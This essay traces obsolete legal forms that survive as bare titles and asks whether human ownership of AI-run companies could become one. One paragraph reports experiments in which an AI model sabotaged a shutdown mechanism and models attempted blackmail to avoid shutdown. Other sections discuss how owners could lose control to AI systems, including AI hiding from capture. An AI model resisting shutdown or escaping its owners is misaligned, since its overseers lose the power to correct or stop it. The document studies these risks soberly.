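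Thornton's enemies could prosecute him again through an "appeal" of murder, a private prosecution that a statute of Henry VII allowed even after an acquittal. Only the dead woman's heir could bring one. Her father was alive, but a parent could not then inherit from a child, so the heir was her eldest brother William, a labourer barely of age. *Trial of Abraham Thornton*, an account published in 1873, describes the appeal as already obsolete in practice. Thornton's enemies therefore revived an old form first, and he responded with an older one.

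In the Court of King's Bench on 17 November, Thornton read from a slip of paper that he was not guilty and was ready to defend himself "by my body". His barrister handed him a pair of new buckskin gauntlets. Thornton put one on and threw down the other, which hit William Ashford on the head. William bent to pick it up, which would have meant accepting the fight, but stopped when somebody whispered to him to let it lie. The barrister explained that he had advised this because of the extraordinary prejudice against Thornton.

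William's barrister protested that trial by battle was obsolete, and that it would be astonishing to let a man answer a charge of murder by committing another. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, corrected him, saying that a killing authorised by law was not murder.

The argument then turned to the exceptions. An accused man lost his right to battle if the evidence against him was overwhelming, and the old books gave the example of someone caught over the body with a bloody knife. William's lawyers filed a sworn statement about footprints, bloodstains and a coarse remark Thornton had made at a dance. Thornton replied with his alibi, giving the distances to the nearest yard. In February 1818 the judges spent hours questioning counsel about medieval authorities and about why nobody had compared Thornton's left shoe with the footprint beside the pit.

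The court ruled for Thornton in April. According to the headnote of *Ashford v Thornton*, he could lose the right to fight only if the evidence left "no possible doubt" of his guilt, and strong suspicion was not enough. Ellenborough said he disliked trial by battle but had to state the law as it was. William, much smaller than Thornton, declined to fight, and Thornton went free.

Nobody had fought a judicial battle in England for centuries, and nobody fought one in 1818. The right was still valuable to Thornton, because the threat of using it saved him from a second jury that might have been hostile. The procedure had legal effect as long as a court would enforce it, even though William's barrister and Ellenborough had both called it obsolete.

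### Why Parliament acted in 1819

In February 1819 the Attorney General introduced a bill to abolish both battle and the appeal. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that the law would in all probability have stayed as it was but for the recent case. In March he said that if William had accepted the challenge, Parliament would have had to pass a retrospective law to stop the fight.

Sir Francis Burdett thought the part of the bill about battle unnecessary, arguing that a law lapsed when the reason for it had gone and that battle had lapsed in the same way as trial by ordeal. He was sorry that William had not gone on, because he would have liked to see whether the Chief Justice would go to a field to watch two men beat each other all day. According to the same Hansard report, John Copley, a barrister supporting the bill, answered that Ellenborough had already said in court that trial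 by battle was still law because Parliament had never repealed it.

Scottish courts took Burdett's view of old laws. According to Hansard, Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, told the Lords in June that Scotland did not need the measure because its courts let laws lapse through disuse. English courts did not, so an English form could go unused for centuries and still bind a judge when someone invoked it.

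Burdett cared more about the appeal, which he wanted to keep as a check on the Crown's power to pardon murderers. He cited the Kennedy brothers, who were pardoned for a murder, he said, because their sister was a lord's mistress. Copley told the House that the victim's widow then brought an appeal, and that the brothers' lawyer advised them to count out 500 guineas in front of her and throw the money into her lap. She took it and dropped the case. Burdett was right that the appeal gave relatives power, but the widow used it to obtain money.

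Eldon had a better reason for abolishing the appeal and battle together. An accuser had once risked his own life by bringing an appeal, and abolishing battle alone would have removed that risk while leaving him free to prosecute someone a jury had already acquitted. The City of London nevertheless petitioned to keep the appeal. Its citizens were exempt from battle, so they could bring appeals without that risk. The Commons rejected Burdett's proposal by 66 votes to 4, and the bill became law on 22 June, fourteen months after the judgment.

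### Resigning from the House of Commons

The rule against MPs resigning is older than most of the fictions covered here. On 2 March 1624 (1623 by the calendar then in use), the Commons resolved that a duly elected member could not give up his seat. *How does an MP resign?* (Spychal, 2026) explains that sitting in Parliament was often inconvenient and expensive, and that the rule stopped members from escaping their duty to their constituencies. *Why can MPs not simply resign their seats?* (Hansard Society, 2026), an unofficial guide from a research charity, adds that the House feared the king would press troublesome members to leave.

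Members could not resign, but they could leave by using a different protection against the king. To stop him buying members with paid posts, Parliament had disqualified anyone who accepted an "office of profit" from the Crown. In 1751 John Pitt, who wanted to give up his seat at Wareham and stand at Dorchester, used this rule when he took the stewardship of the Chiltern Hundreds, a royal estate in Buckinghamshire. The office had lost its duties and income long before. Members have used it ever since, and they also use a similar office at the Manor of Northstead in Yorkshire.

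A member who wants to leave writes to the Chancellor of the Exchequer and asks for one of the offices. The Chancellor signs a warrant, the seat becomes vacant, and the previous steward's appointment ends. Because there are two offices, two members can leave at about the same time. Neither post is paid, so calling it an office of profit was false. Parliament has put the pretence into statute in section 4 of the *House of Commons Disqualification Act 1975*, which provides that both offices "shall be treated as included" among those that disqualify a member.

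Parliament could have adopted a simpler method at any time. In the 1770s a member proposed a bill to allow voluntary resignation, but the Prime Minister, Lord North, feared that opponents would use it to fight by-elections. Gladstone later objected that the appointment seemed to honour disgraced members, such as one who had fled to America in debt, so the government stopped describing it as an honour. In 2011 Hilary Benn suggested that members resign by letter to the Speaker instead. According to the Hansard Society, the Leader of the House replied that the existing arrangement "has served us well for 260 years".

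The Chancellor's part in this is almost a formality, but Chancellors have refused a few applicants, the last in 1842. In July 2026 Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, asked to leave his seat to fight it again at a by-election. In *Davey* (2026), the Liberal Democrat leader urged the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, to use her power to stop Farage until an investigation into him had finished. Reeves granted Farage's request that day, although STV News' *Chancellor accepts Nigel Farage's resignation as MP for 'farce' by-election* quotes her as calling the contest a farce and a "desperate distraction".

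If she had refused, Farage would have had a grievance much like William Ashford's, since an opponent would have beaten him with a power everyone thought obsolete. Parliament might then have found time for Benn's letter. This is far from certain, because the refusals before 1842 did not end the practice.

### The Crown as lord of all land

A freeholder in England has an "estate" in the land, which in practice means ownership without a time limit, and holds it from the Crown as lord. Scotland abolished the equivalent in 2004. In England, the lords between owner and Crown had mostly disappeared much earlier. A statute of 1290 stopped landowners from adding new layers of lordship when they sold freehold land, and Parliament ended the Crown's main feudal payments in 1660. An English householder therefore has no feudal superior who can charge for permission to build an extension.

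The theory still has one regular use. Suppose a company that owns a polluted factory site goes bankrupt, and the liquidator gives up the site because cleaning it would cost more than the land is worth. The freehold ends, and the site normally returns to the Crown. Officials then try to find a buyer, and meanwhile avoid acting as owners so that the Crown does not become liable for the pollution.

Parliament could replace this with a short rule about land that nobody owns. In the 2000s the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, considered a project on the remaining feudal rules but put it off. Few people outside the legal profession would have noticed abolition, because freeholders can already sell their houses, mortgage them or leave them by will, and could do the same afterwards.

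### Shareholders and managers

Calling shareholders "owners" of a company was never exact, because in law they own shares and the company owns its property. The House of Lords applied this strictly in 1925 to a man who had sold his timber to his own company before a fire destroyed it. He held all the shares, some through nominees, but he could not claim on insurance policies in his own name because the timber was no longer his. Still, such a shareholder controls the company and takes its profits, so "owner" describes him well enough.

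It describes a small investor in a railway much less well. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking. At the start of 1930 these held about 49 per cent of all the wealth of such companies and about 22 per cent of the national wealth. Berle and Means sorted them by who had the power to choose the board of directors:

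| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group owning nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| Holders of a majority of the shares | 5% | 2% |
| Holders of a large minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| People using a legal device, such as a chain of companies | 21% | 22% |
| The managers | 44% | 58% |
| A court-appointed receiver | 1% | Negligible |

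The Pennsylvania Railroad was in the managers' group. It had nearly 200,000 shareholders. The largest held about a third of one per cent of the shares, and the top twenty together held 2.7 per cent. The managers sent out the voting forms before each annual meeting and named the people who would cast the votes. A dissatisfied shareholder could sign the form, throw it away or pay to campaign against the board. Almost nobody campaigned, so the directors in effect chose their own successors.

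Legal devices could separate ownership from control further. The Van Sweringen brothers of Cleveland built a pyramid in which each company held a controlling stake in the one below. By investing less than $20 million, they controlled eight major railways with more than $2 billion in assets.

Berle and Means concluded that shareholders had exchanged control for an income and a share they could easily sell, and had given up the right to have the company run only for them. They did not think the law should respond by making the managers owners, because managers had earned no right to run the company for themselves. In their view, the community could therefore require both shareholders and managers to serve wider interests.

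Critics have attacked both Berle and Means's evidence and what they inferred from it. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin argued in 1974 that Berle and Means had solid information for only about half the companies they classified as management-controlled, and had presumed the rest. A family could also hide a controlling stake behind several names. In 1983 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland reexamined data from the period and found no clear difference in profits or executive pay between companies controlled by managers and those controlled by large shareholders. If managers had escaped shareholder control, one would expect them at least to have paid themselves more.

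Shareholders also kept powers that managers had to take seriously. They elect the directors and vote on most mergers. In 1965 the lawyer Henry Manne explained how even passive shareholders can discipline managers by selling. When shareholders sell because of bad management, the share price falls, and an outsider can buy a majority cheaply and replace the board. Directors normally decide on dividends, but in 1919 a Michigan court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay its shareholders about $19 million after Henry Ford had tried to keep the money in the business.

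These replies are good evidence that a share is more than a bare title, but weaker evidence that shareholders are in charge. Takeovers are expensive, and since the 1980s American boards have been able to block many of them by threatening to issue cheap new shares to every shareholder except the bidder.

Since then, shareholding has become concentrated again, mostly among institutions that invest other people's money. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in 2019 that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, held on average about a fifth of the shares in S&P 500 companies, up from about a twentieth in 1998. Their support can decide a contest for board seats. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board because the large funds voted for some of its candidates. Managers are easier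 to remove than they were in 1932, but savers whose pensions are in the funds usually have no say in the decision.

A statute naming the managers as owners would not ratify this arrangement. Managers have much of the control, but shareholders still receive the dividends and the proceeds when they sell their shares. The statute would take that money from them unless it also created a new right to it, which would closely resemble a share.

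### Renner on ownership

Karl Renner, a socialist lawyer who later became president of Austria, had a general explanation for forms that survive in this way. He argued that a legal rule's social function, meaning what the rule does in economic life, can change completely while the rule stays the same. He first published this explanation in 1904 and expanded it in 1929 in a book translated as *The Institutions of Private Law and Their Social Functions*.

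His main example was the ownership of things. Under the rule, the owner may use his property as he likes and everyone else must leave it alone. When a craftsman owned his house, workshop and tools, this rule protected his control over his own work. The wording of property law stayed the same, and a factory owner had the same right over his machines. But his workers had no tools of their own and could earn a living only by signing employment contracts, so his right over things gave him power over people.

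Renner thought contracts and other legal rules, which he called "complementary institutions", then took over the owner's functions one by one. An owner could lease the factory, borrow against it, hire a manager to run it, or turn it into a company and hold shares. Eventually he might do nothing except receive an income. Berle and Means later measured the same process in American companies, although they were not socialists and drew different conclusions.

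Although Renner was a Marxist, he did not think economic change altered legal rules by itself. He thought people had to change the rules deliberately, and that a society could change greatly before they did. He saw the beginnings of a response in the public law growing up around property, such as labour protection and social insurance, and he hoped legislatures would go further. But he left largely open how and when legal rules change.

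The history of the entail fits Renner's theory closely. The rule of 1285 stayed in force for centuries while families used recoveries to make entailed land saleable, and even in 1833 Parliament replaced only the lawsuit. The company fits less well. The definition of ownership may not have changed, but shareholders could safely leave the management to others because Parliament had made large changes to the law around it. Acts passed in the middle of the nineteenth century made companies easy to form and limited their members' liability.

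### What separates the abolished forms from the survivors

Five conditions seem to affect whether a form ends: the burden of keeping it, the danger that someone will use it, a ready replacement, people who would lose if it ended, and a legislature with a reason to act. Seven cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters, particularly because several conditions often occur together.

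| Form | Cost of keeping it | Danger | Replacement | Main losers from abolition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial by battle and the appeal | Almost none before 1817 | A fight to the death | Jury trial | Relatives of victims | Ended 1819 |
| Common recovery | Fees, delay | Mistakes that could cost a family its land | A registered deed | Court officers | Ended 1833 |
| Invented lease in ejectment | Some expense and confusion | An occupier might ignore the papers | A plain writ | Hardly anyone | Ended 1852 |
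| Scottish superiority | Fees for permission | A superior could obstruct building | Outright ownership | Superiors | Ended 2004 |
| Resignation by Crown office | A letter and a warrant | The Chancellor might refuse | A letter to the Speaker | Hardly anyone | Survives |
| Crown lordship in England | Almost none | Slight | Outright ownership | Hardly anyone | Survives |
| Shareholder ownership | Disputed | Disputed | None that people agree on | Millions of savers | Survives |

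Cost distinguishes the abolished forms from the surviving ones fairly well. The recovery, ejectment and the superiority all cost ordinary owners money, while the Chiltern Hundreds cost nobody enough to prompt a campaign for abolition. But cost does little to explain when a form was abolished. Landowners paid for recoveries for more than three centuries, and North Carolina kept the fictitious John Doe for decades after New York had dropped him.

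On the Attorney General's evidence, danger almost fully explains the timing of abolition in 1819. It also helps to explain the Scottish reform, because a few superiors were using an almost empty title to demand money. But the Commons kept its resignation procedure even though several Chancellors refused to let members resign. Misuse of a form may lead to abolition only when it frightens or annoys many people, not just one politician.

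A replacement was essential where people used the old form to get something they needed. Parliament could not have banned recoveries without providing the deed that replaced them. But having a replacement available is not enough to end a form. A resignation letter could easily replace the form MPs use to leave the Commons, yet that form survives.

The evidence is mixed on whether a form survives because people would lose by its abolition. Court officers delayed reform while they had no promise of compensation, and Scottish superiors were paid for their feuduties. Relatives of murder victims received nothing for losing the right to bring an appeal of murder, probably because nobody knew in advance who they would be and only four members voted for them. A form can also survive for centuries when hardly anyone would lose by its abolition. Shareholders would be by far the largest group of losers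 in the table, and their ownership has survived. But ownership also still does a great deal for them, so it is unclear from this case whether their number or its usefulness protects it.

The condition that a legislature must have a reason to act is the hardest to test, because one can easily infer the reason from the fact that the legislature acted. Better evidence comes from reforms that had support but still waited for parliamentary time, such as Campbell's land bills and the abolition of Scottish feudalism.

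## Human ownership of what AI systems run: the law now, and how control could leave it

Shareholders in the Pennsylvania Railroad let human managers run the company. Owners can now leave many business decisions to AI systems, but they still own the business. Under American law, an AI system cannot own property. A human or a company holds title to whatever the system manages, and the company normally has human owners.

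### What human owners have today

Suppose Maria Ortiz owns all the shares in a company that holds title to a warehouse, where an AI system orders the stock, sets the prices and pays the suppliers. Ortiz votes for the company's directors and receives its dividends. She can sell her shares, close the business or switch the system off. If the system orders ten thousand umbrellas by mistake, the company has to pay for them, and Ortiz could lose everything she invested.

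This is formal human ownership, the legal position in which humans, directly or through companies, are the registered owners of assets. It is not a legal fiction, because the records accurately name the owners and anyone with a better claim can prove it in court. It is also not a bare title, because Ortiz can still use the business, make decisions about it and profit from it.

Ortiz's ownership would become a bare title only if she lost both the power to make decisions and the profit. She would lose that power only under AI control, which means that, in practice, AI systems make the decisions about an asset and humans cannot reverse them. Delegation alone is not enough, because an owner who never looks at the prices but could change them at any time still has the power to set them. If an AI system did control the warehouse but Ortiz still received every dividend, she would be in much the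 same position as the railway's small shareholders, who had an income without control.

Like Abraham Thornton's right to trial by battle, Ortiz's title would still have some force after years of disuse, as long as somebody would enforce it. It would be enough if the bank would freeze the company's account when her directors asked, or if a court would order it to, however long she had left the system alone.

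### State laws on AI personhood

Only a legal person can own property, so a rule that AI is not a person also stops it from owning anything. Idaho has had such a rule since July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Utah and North Dakota have passed similar measures. Tennessee followed in April 2026, after a House vote of 93 to 2. Under the new law, according to FastDemocracy's summary, "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, a program, computer hardware or "any type of machine". Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which include companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run AI systems for public office.

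| State | What the measure says about AI | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | It cannot receive personhood | In force since July 2022 |
| Utah, North Dakota | Government bodies may not recognise it as a legal person | Enacted |
| Tennessee | It is not a "person" in the state code | Enacted in April |
| Oklahoma | It cannot have personhood | Passed the House but did not become law |
| Missouri | It cannot be a person, own property or hold company office | Did not pass |
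| Ohio | It cannot be a person, own property or be a manager | Under consideration in May |
| Kentucky | It cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September |

The Missouri bill was among the broadest. According to LegiList's *SB 1474*, it would have barred AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, and attributed any assets associated with an AI system to the people or organisations responsible for it. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the sponsor of a similar bill told a March hearing he had tried an AI companion and it had never told him he was wrong. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) lists only one AI measure that the legislature passed that session, a ban on advertising AI as able to provide therapy. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*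 covers the Ohio proposal, and James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) covers the Kentucky one.

Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that he hoped to bring some of his ideas back, although he could introduce only eight bills a year.

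The enacted laws changed little when they passed, because AI systems already could not own property in those states. Federal patent law is similar, since a court held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor. The new laws may matter more later, because they make it harder for state courts and agencies to stretch the word "person" to cover software, as American courts once did to give companies constitutional rights. But they do not limit what an owner can delegate, so a Tennessee company can still let an AI system make every decision about its warehouse.

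### A company with no human members

An AI system might not need to be a legal person if it could direct a company with no human owners. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has made this argument since 2014, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) discusses it.

Suppose Ortiz forms a limited liability company, or LLC, a business whose owners are called members. She transfers the warehouse to the company and signs an operating agreement, its governing contract, which requires it to do whatever a particular AI system decides. Then she resigns as its only member. The company still owns the warehouse and can sign contracts, but no human owns the company.

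The obvious obstacle is that under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for the states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the Act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and this limit is not among them, so Ortiz could perhaps have removed it before she resigned. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement". Bayern thinks this comes close to letting a company exist indefinitely with no members.

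Fagan finds the LLC the most promising route but still thinks the law probably prohibits entities without humans in charge. A judge could say that the grace periods exist for ordinary gaps in membership, such as the one after a sole owner dies, and do not let an owner abandon a company to software. Other types of business are more restrictive. Delaware requires every corporate director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The Model Business Corporation Act lets shareholders do without a board if they all agree, but the shareholders then keep control themselves. A partnership has traditionally needed at least two partners.

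The state personhood laws may not close this gap. According to LegiPlex's *Tennessee 2025-2026 Regular Session*, Tennessee's definition of "person" still includes corporations and other organisations. A memberless LLC that follows software's instructions would be such an organisation, with no claim that the software itself is a person. Even the Missouri bill might have left the gap open, because the "organization" responsible for the AI system's assets could have been the memberless LLC itself.

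If Bayern is right, formal human ownership of the warehouse could end through private paperwork, without legislation. The AI system would still own nothing, but nobody would have a shareholder's right to replace it or take the profits.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would continue to own. The main reason for the proposal is that it is hard to tell which AI system did what.

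They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents built by other companies. Three months later, two FBI officers knock on his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one approved the connection.

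An A-corp would have a public registration naming its human owner. The owner would give an AI manager a master key, a secret code that proves a message comes from the company. The manager could use this key to spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It could also give other agents limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission electronically before accepting an instruction. Anything done with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act, so the company could not escape liability by arguing that an agent had exceeded its role.

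The owner would normally risk only what she had invested. Courts could make her pay more if, for example, she had given the company too little money to cover its likely debts or had personally ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues expect limited liability to encourage people to use A-corps, but they think the law should eventually require an A-corp for any AI agent that takes significant actions in public.

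Making the owner liable would not prevent harm that she could not have foreseen, so the A-corp is also meant to influence the AI systems directly. An AI system needs resources, especially computing power, to pursue any goal. If the A-corp has to pay damages, the system has less to spend, which gives it a reason to avoid causing harm. It also has a reason to give permissions only to agents that share its goal, since any other agent might waste the money. A-corps whose systems chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Over time, the surviving companies should therefore each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals, and the law could treat each one as a single actor.

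Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise "decentralized autonomous organizations", companies whose members can govern them through an algorithm. Tennessee does so even though it has declared that software is not a person.

The owner of an A-corp would have much more than a bare title, because she would be entitled to the profits. But if she takes all the assets as dividends and closes the company, the AI system has nothing left for its own goals, and the threat of a fine loses its effect. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They suggest that an owner might pay a successful AI manager a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the assets as it likes. The incentives would then work better because part of the benefit would have moved from the human to the AI system. The owner also might not receive her dividends, since an AI system with the master key could spend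 the money before she asked for it. She could sue, but that would help only if a court could still reach the assets.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth until AI systems controlled much of the economy. They answer that someone will receive the profits of automation in any case, quite possibly the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay. Voters could also ban AI systems from critical industries or let an A-corp grow only after it had proved trustworthy.

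This is a good answer as long as voters keep their influence over governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they might lose it. States have historically needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave governments a reason to educate them and extend their political rights. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The tax that Arbel and colleagues propose as a remedy could therefore weaken the political power needed to keep it in place. This is a prediction about how governments respond to incentives, and a state with strong elections might resist the pressure for a long time.

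### AI that nobody can trace to an owner

Fagan's main subject is AI whose owner nobody can identify. He imagines software that collects articles from the internet, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter and charges a fee. If the record of who owned the software disappeared, it could carry on as before. It might even gain an advantage over its competitors, because the government would find it hard to tax. Some owners might hide their connection to an AI system to avoid tax, or to avoid paying for accidents it caused.

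When the origin of the software is known, Fagan would use an old rule called accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. In his example, a company called Parent, Inc. owns an AI system that looks for gaps between existing patents. Without telling anyone, the system sets up a second business, Orphan, Inc., to sell medical software based on its discoveries. Present law probably would not allow this. But even if the law changed, Fagan would give Orphan to Parent, because companies would invest less in useful AI systems if they could lose whatever those systems created.

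If nobody can trace the software, Fagan would decide ownership by where it was running. If it was on a firm's private server, the firm would own it. If it was on a large cloud service such as Amazon's, he would apply the rule for wild animals, which belong to whoever captures them first, because Amazon would have no more control over the software than anyone else. The first person to get past the encryption and take control of the code would own it. Fagan takes this principle from the Roman jurist Gaius. American law now forbids breaking into other people's cloud accounts, so a legislature would have to make an exception for these captures.

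Some systems would cost more to capture than they were worth, and for these the government or a charity could offer a bounty. Fagan thinks it would be pointless for the government to declare itself the owner, because it would have no control until somebody captured the code. He also rejects making the AI system its own legal owner, because it could create untraceable copies to do its work and collect its income, and so avoid taxes as a human might.

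His capture rule would prevent one kind of bare title, since nobody could become the owner without first taking control. But if an AI system were so good at hiding or moving between computers that no human could capture it, it would have no owner under the rule.

### What AI systems already decide

Owners already leave many decisions to software. Uber's system raises fares when demand rises, and Fagan points out that no Netflix employee adjusts the recommendations each customer sees. In early 2026, Arbel and colleagues described AI systems that had planned and hosted a live event and finished programming tasks that would take experts nearly five hours. The systems made many decisions that no human reviewed. By the end of the year, the best systems often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

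There is less evidence of AI systems running whole companies. Fagan mentions International Holding Company, a large business in the United Arab Emirates, which has used AI to observe its board, a very different role from voting on it. The Tennessee sponsors worried about robot chief executives, but that title does not show who can overrule the robot. In Delaware, for example, a corporation's human directors have ultimate charge of its business, so they could overrule a robot chief executive.

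These examples show that many owners no longer check individual decisions, but not that they would be unable to take those decisions back. Uber can change its pricing formula, and a business that lets an agent spend $100 can lower the limit to $50.

Some laboratory tests give more direct evidence on whether humans can reverse what AI systems do. Arbel and colleagues describe 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine" to shut down rather than to allow itself to be shut down. In other tests, models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. These results are evidence that an AI system may work against a particular safeguard. They are weaker evidence about ownership, because an owner usually has several other ways to stop a system, such as cutting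 off its computing power or closing its bank account.

### How owners could lose control

Fagan describes how human oversight could disappear without any director neglecting a duty. Suppose an AI system prepares tax returns and updates itself when the rules change. At first, the company's directors might ask human tax specialists to check each update. Once the system outperformed the specialists, their checks would add little, and the directors might meet their legal obligations by confirming that the software was up to date.

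*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why handing decisions to AI systems could be hard to undo. Companies that insisted on human decisions would fall behind competitors that did not. As AI systems made business faster and more complicated, people would need more AI to keep up and would gradually lose the skills to take over again. Eventually, switching the systems off could be like switching off the power grid. The owners would keep the legal right to do it but could not use that right without destroying their own livelihoods, so the AI systems would be in control even if none had ever disobeyed an instruction.

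People could lose control in this way without anyone becoming poorer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which humans remain wealthy but have less and less say in what the economy does. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and most of them get their money by working. If AI systems did nearly all the work, people would depend on dividends or government payments. They might live very well while most economic activity went into building computers and running calculations that served no human purpose.

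Owners could be rich without directing the economy if AI systems kept most of their companies' profits and decided how to spend them. Suppose Ortiz's company earns $10 million a year. If it pays her the whole amount, she decides what to do with it. But if the AI system keeps $9 million to build data centres, she directs only the remaining $1 million, even though her shares may rise in value every year and make her richer on paper.

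She could elect directors who promised higher dividends, or ask a court to order a payment, as Ford's shareholders once did. But if rival companies kept reinvesting, hers might fall behind and lose value, so she would have a reason to leave the money in the company. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest where competition has this effect. It is weaker where owners can take out their profits without ruining the business, because they can then spend them on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves", in which case no human would be entitled to the profits.

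"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a worse possibility, "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy is still growing. AI systems might use land and energy more profitably than humans could, pushing up the price of both. Companies might also stop supplying some human necessities because serving AI systems paid better. People without shares or government support would probably suffer first. Shareholders could go on receiving dividends for some time, so their ownership would be more than a bare legal title, even if the money no longer bought enough food and heating.

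## Would the law end formal human ownership?

Suppose a thousand people own all the shares in Harrow Freight, a company that pays them $100 million a year. AI systems choose the routes, negotiate the contracts and write the software that every depot uses. The human directors sign whatever the systems put in front of them, because no human understands the business well enough to run it for a day. The AI systems clearly control the company, but the shareholders have more than bare title because they still receive the money.

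Four things could happen to their ownership:

| Outcome | The shares | The $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| The law keeps human title | They stay as they are | It continues |
| A statute abolishes human title | They end, or pass to a body run by AI | It ends, unless the statute replaces it |
| "Ownership" comes to mean less | They still exist, with fewer rights attached | It shrinks or becomes discretionary |
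| The owners try to use their title again | They vote to replace the AI systems, or to take more money | It depends on who wins |

People have argued since at least 2009 about whether AI systems would respect human property, and the argument intensified at the end of 2025. It has mostly been about whether humans would keep their wealth. The history of the abolished forms is a better guide to the legal steps by which humans might lose it.

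### Why AI systems might respect the shares

In *Prefer law to values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared humans living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who will respect their savings. Hanson thought humans could prosper for a long time if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. Harrow's AI systems would rely on property law whenever they leased a warehouse from another AI-run company, so they would have a reason not to weaken it by cancelling the shares.

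Matthew Barnett applies similar reasoning to an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he points out that if a system of roughly human ability stole, it would risk being deactivated and making no more paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could do better by earning money and buying paperclips.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also worked on the A-corp proposal, recommend giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies already have. Their argument depends partly on AI systems wanting to hire humans, for example to maintain data centres. Harrow's shareholders do no work for the company, so this demand for labour gives them little protection.

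In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AI property rights would protect even people who live entirely on investments. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth, since they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. By the same reasoning, AI systems that took human property would make their own less secure.

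*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, starts from a simple test of when taking property would pay:

*Value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the human would produce with it*

An investor seeking a 5 per cent return would pay $2 billion for a permanent income of $100 million a year. Harrow's shareholders produce nothing with their shares, so the right-hand side is zero. On this test, their only protection is that taking the shares might cost more than $2 billion. Assadi in effect claims that the cost would be far higher, because it includes the damage to everyone's confidence in property.

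### Would AI systems fear being next?

Assadi's main evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took most land and factories without payment. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the country needed, including peasants, who could respond by growing less grain. Harrow's shareholders do not drive lorries, so they could not withhold that work if they lost their dividends.

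Daniel Filan, the interviewer, made a similar objection. He suggested that AI systems could exclude humans who produce nothing and protect every system that is still useful. Assadi replied that useful systems later become obsolete, so a system that expects better models to replace it would not want a rule that the unproductive lose their savings. Assadi also asked why, if upgrades might keep old systems useful indefinitely, humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought this would probably be much harder, since engineers can inspect and alter an AI system far more easily than a brain.

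The history of property law doesn't give Assadi enough support. Justinian abolished the bare Roman title and the Scottish Parliament ended many superiorities, both without compensation, yet nobody seems to have concluded that farms and houses would be next. People could see that the law had singled out a narrow class of rights. AI systems might likewise see human shareholdings as a narrow class.

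One of Assadi's own examples also points in this direction. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's government still removed them from their land. Assadi says this made other tribes less willing to trust American negotiators and worsened later wars. This damage was real, but it did not prevent the removal, and white settlers kept buying and selling land with confidence. He thinks AI systems are less likely to treat humans as outsiders if many different systems develop gradually inside human institutions.

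His proposal would also reduce the income of Harrow's shareholders. AI systems would own themselves and could demand wages, while humans would keep their land and companies, much as former slaveholders kept other property after abolition. If Harrow's systems asked for $60 million a year, the shareholders would keep $40 million. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, expects developers to respond by training systems that choose to give their wages back. But the shareholders' income would then depend on what the AI systems valued, and Hanson had recommended relying on law to avoid that.

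### The dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

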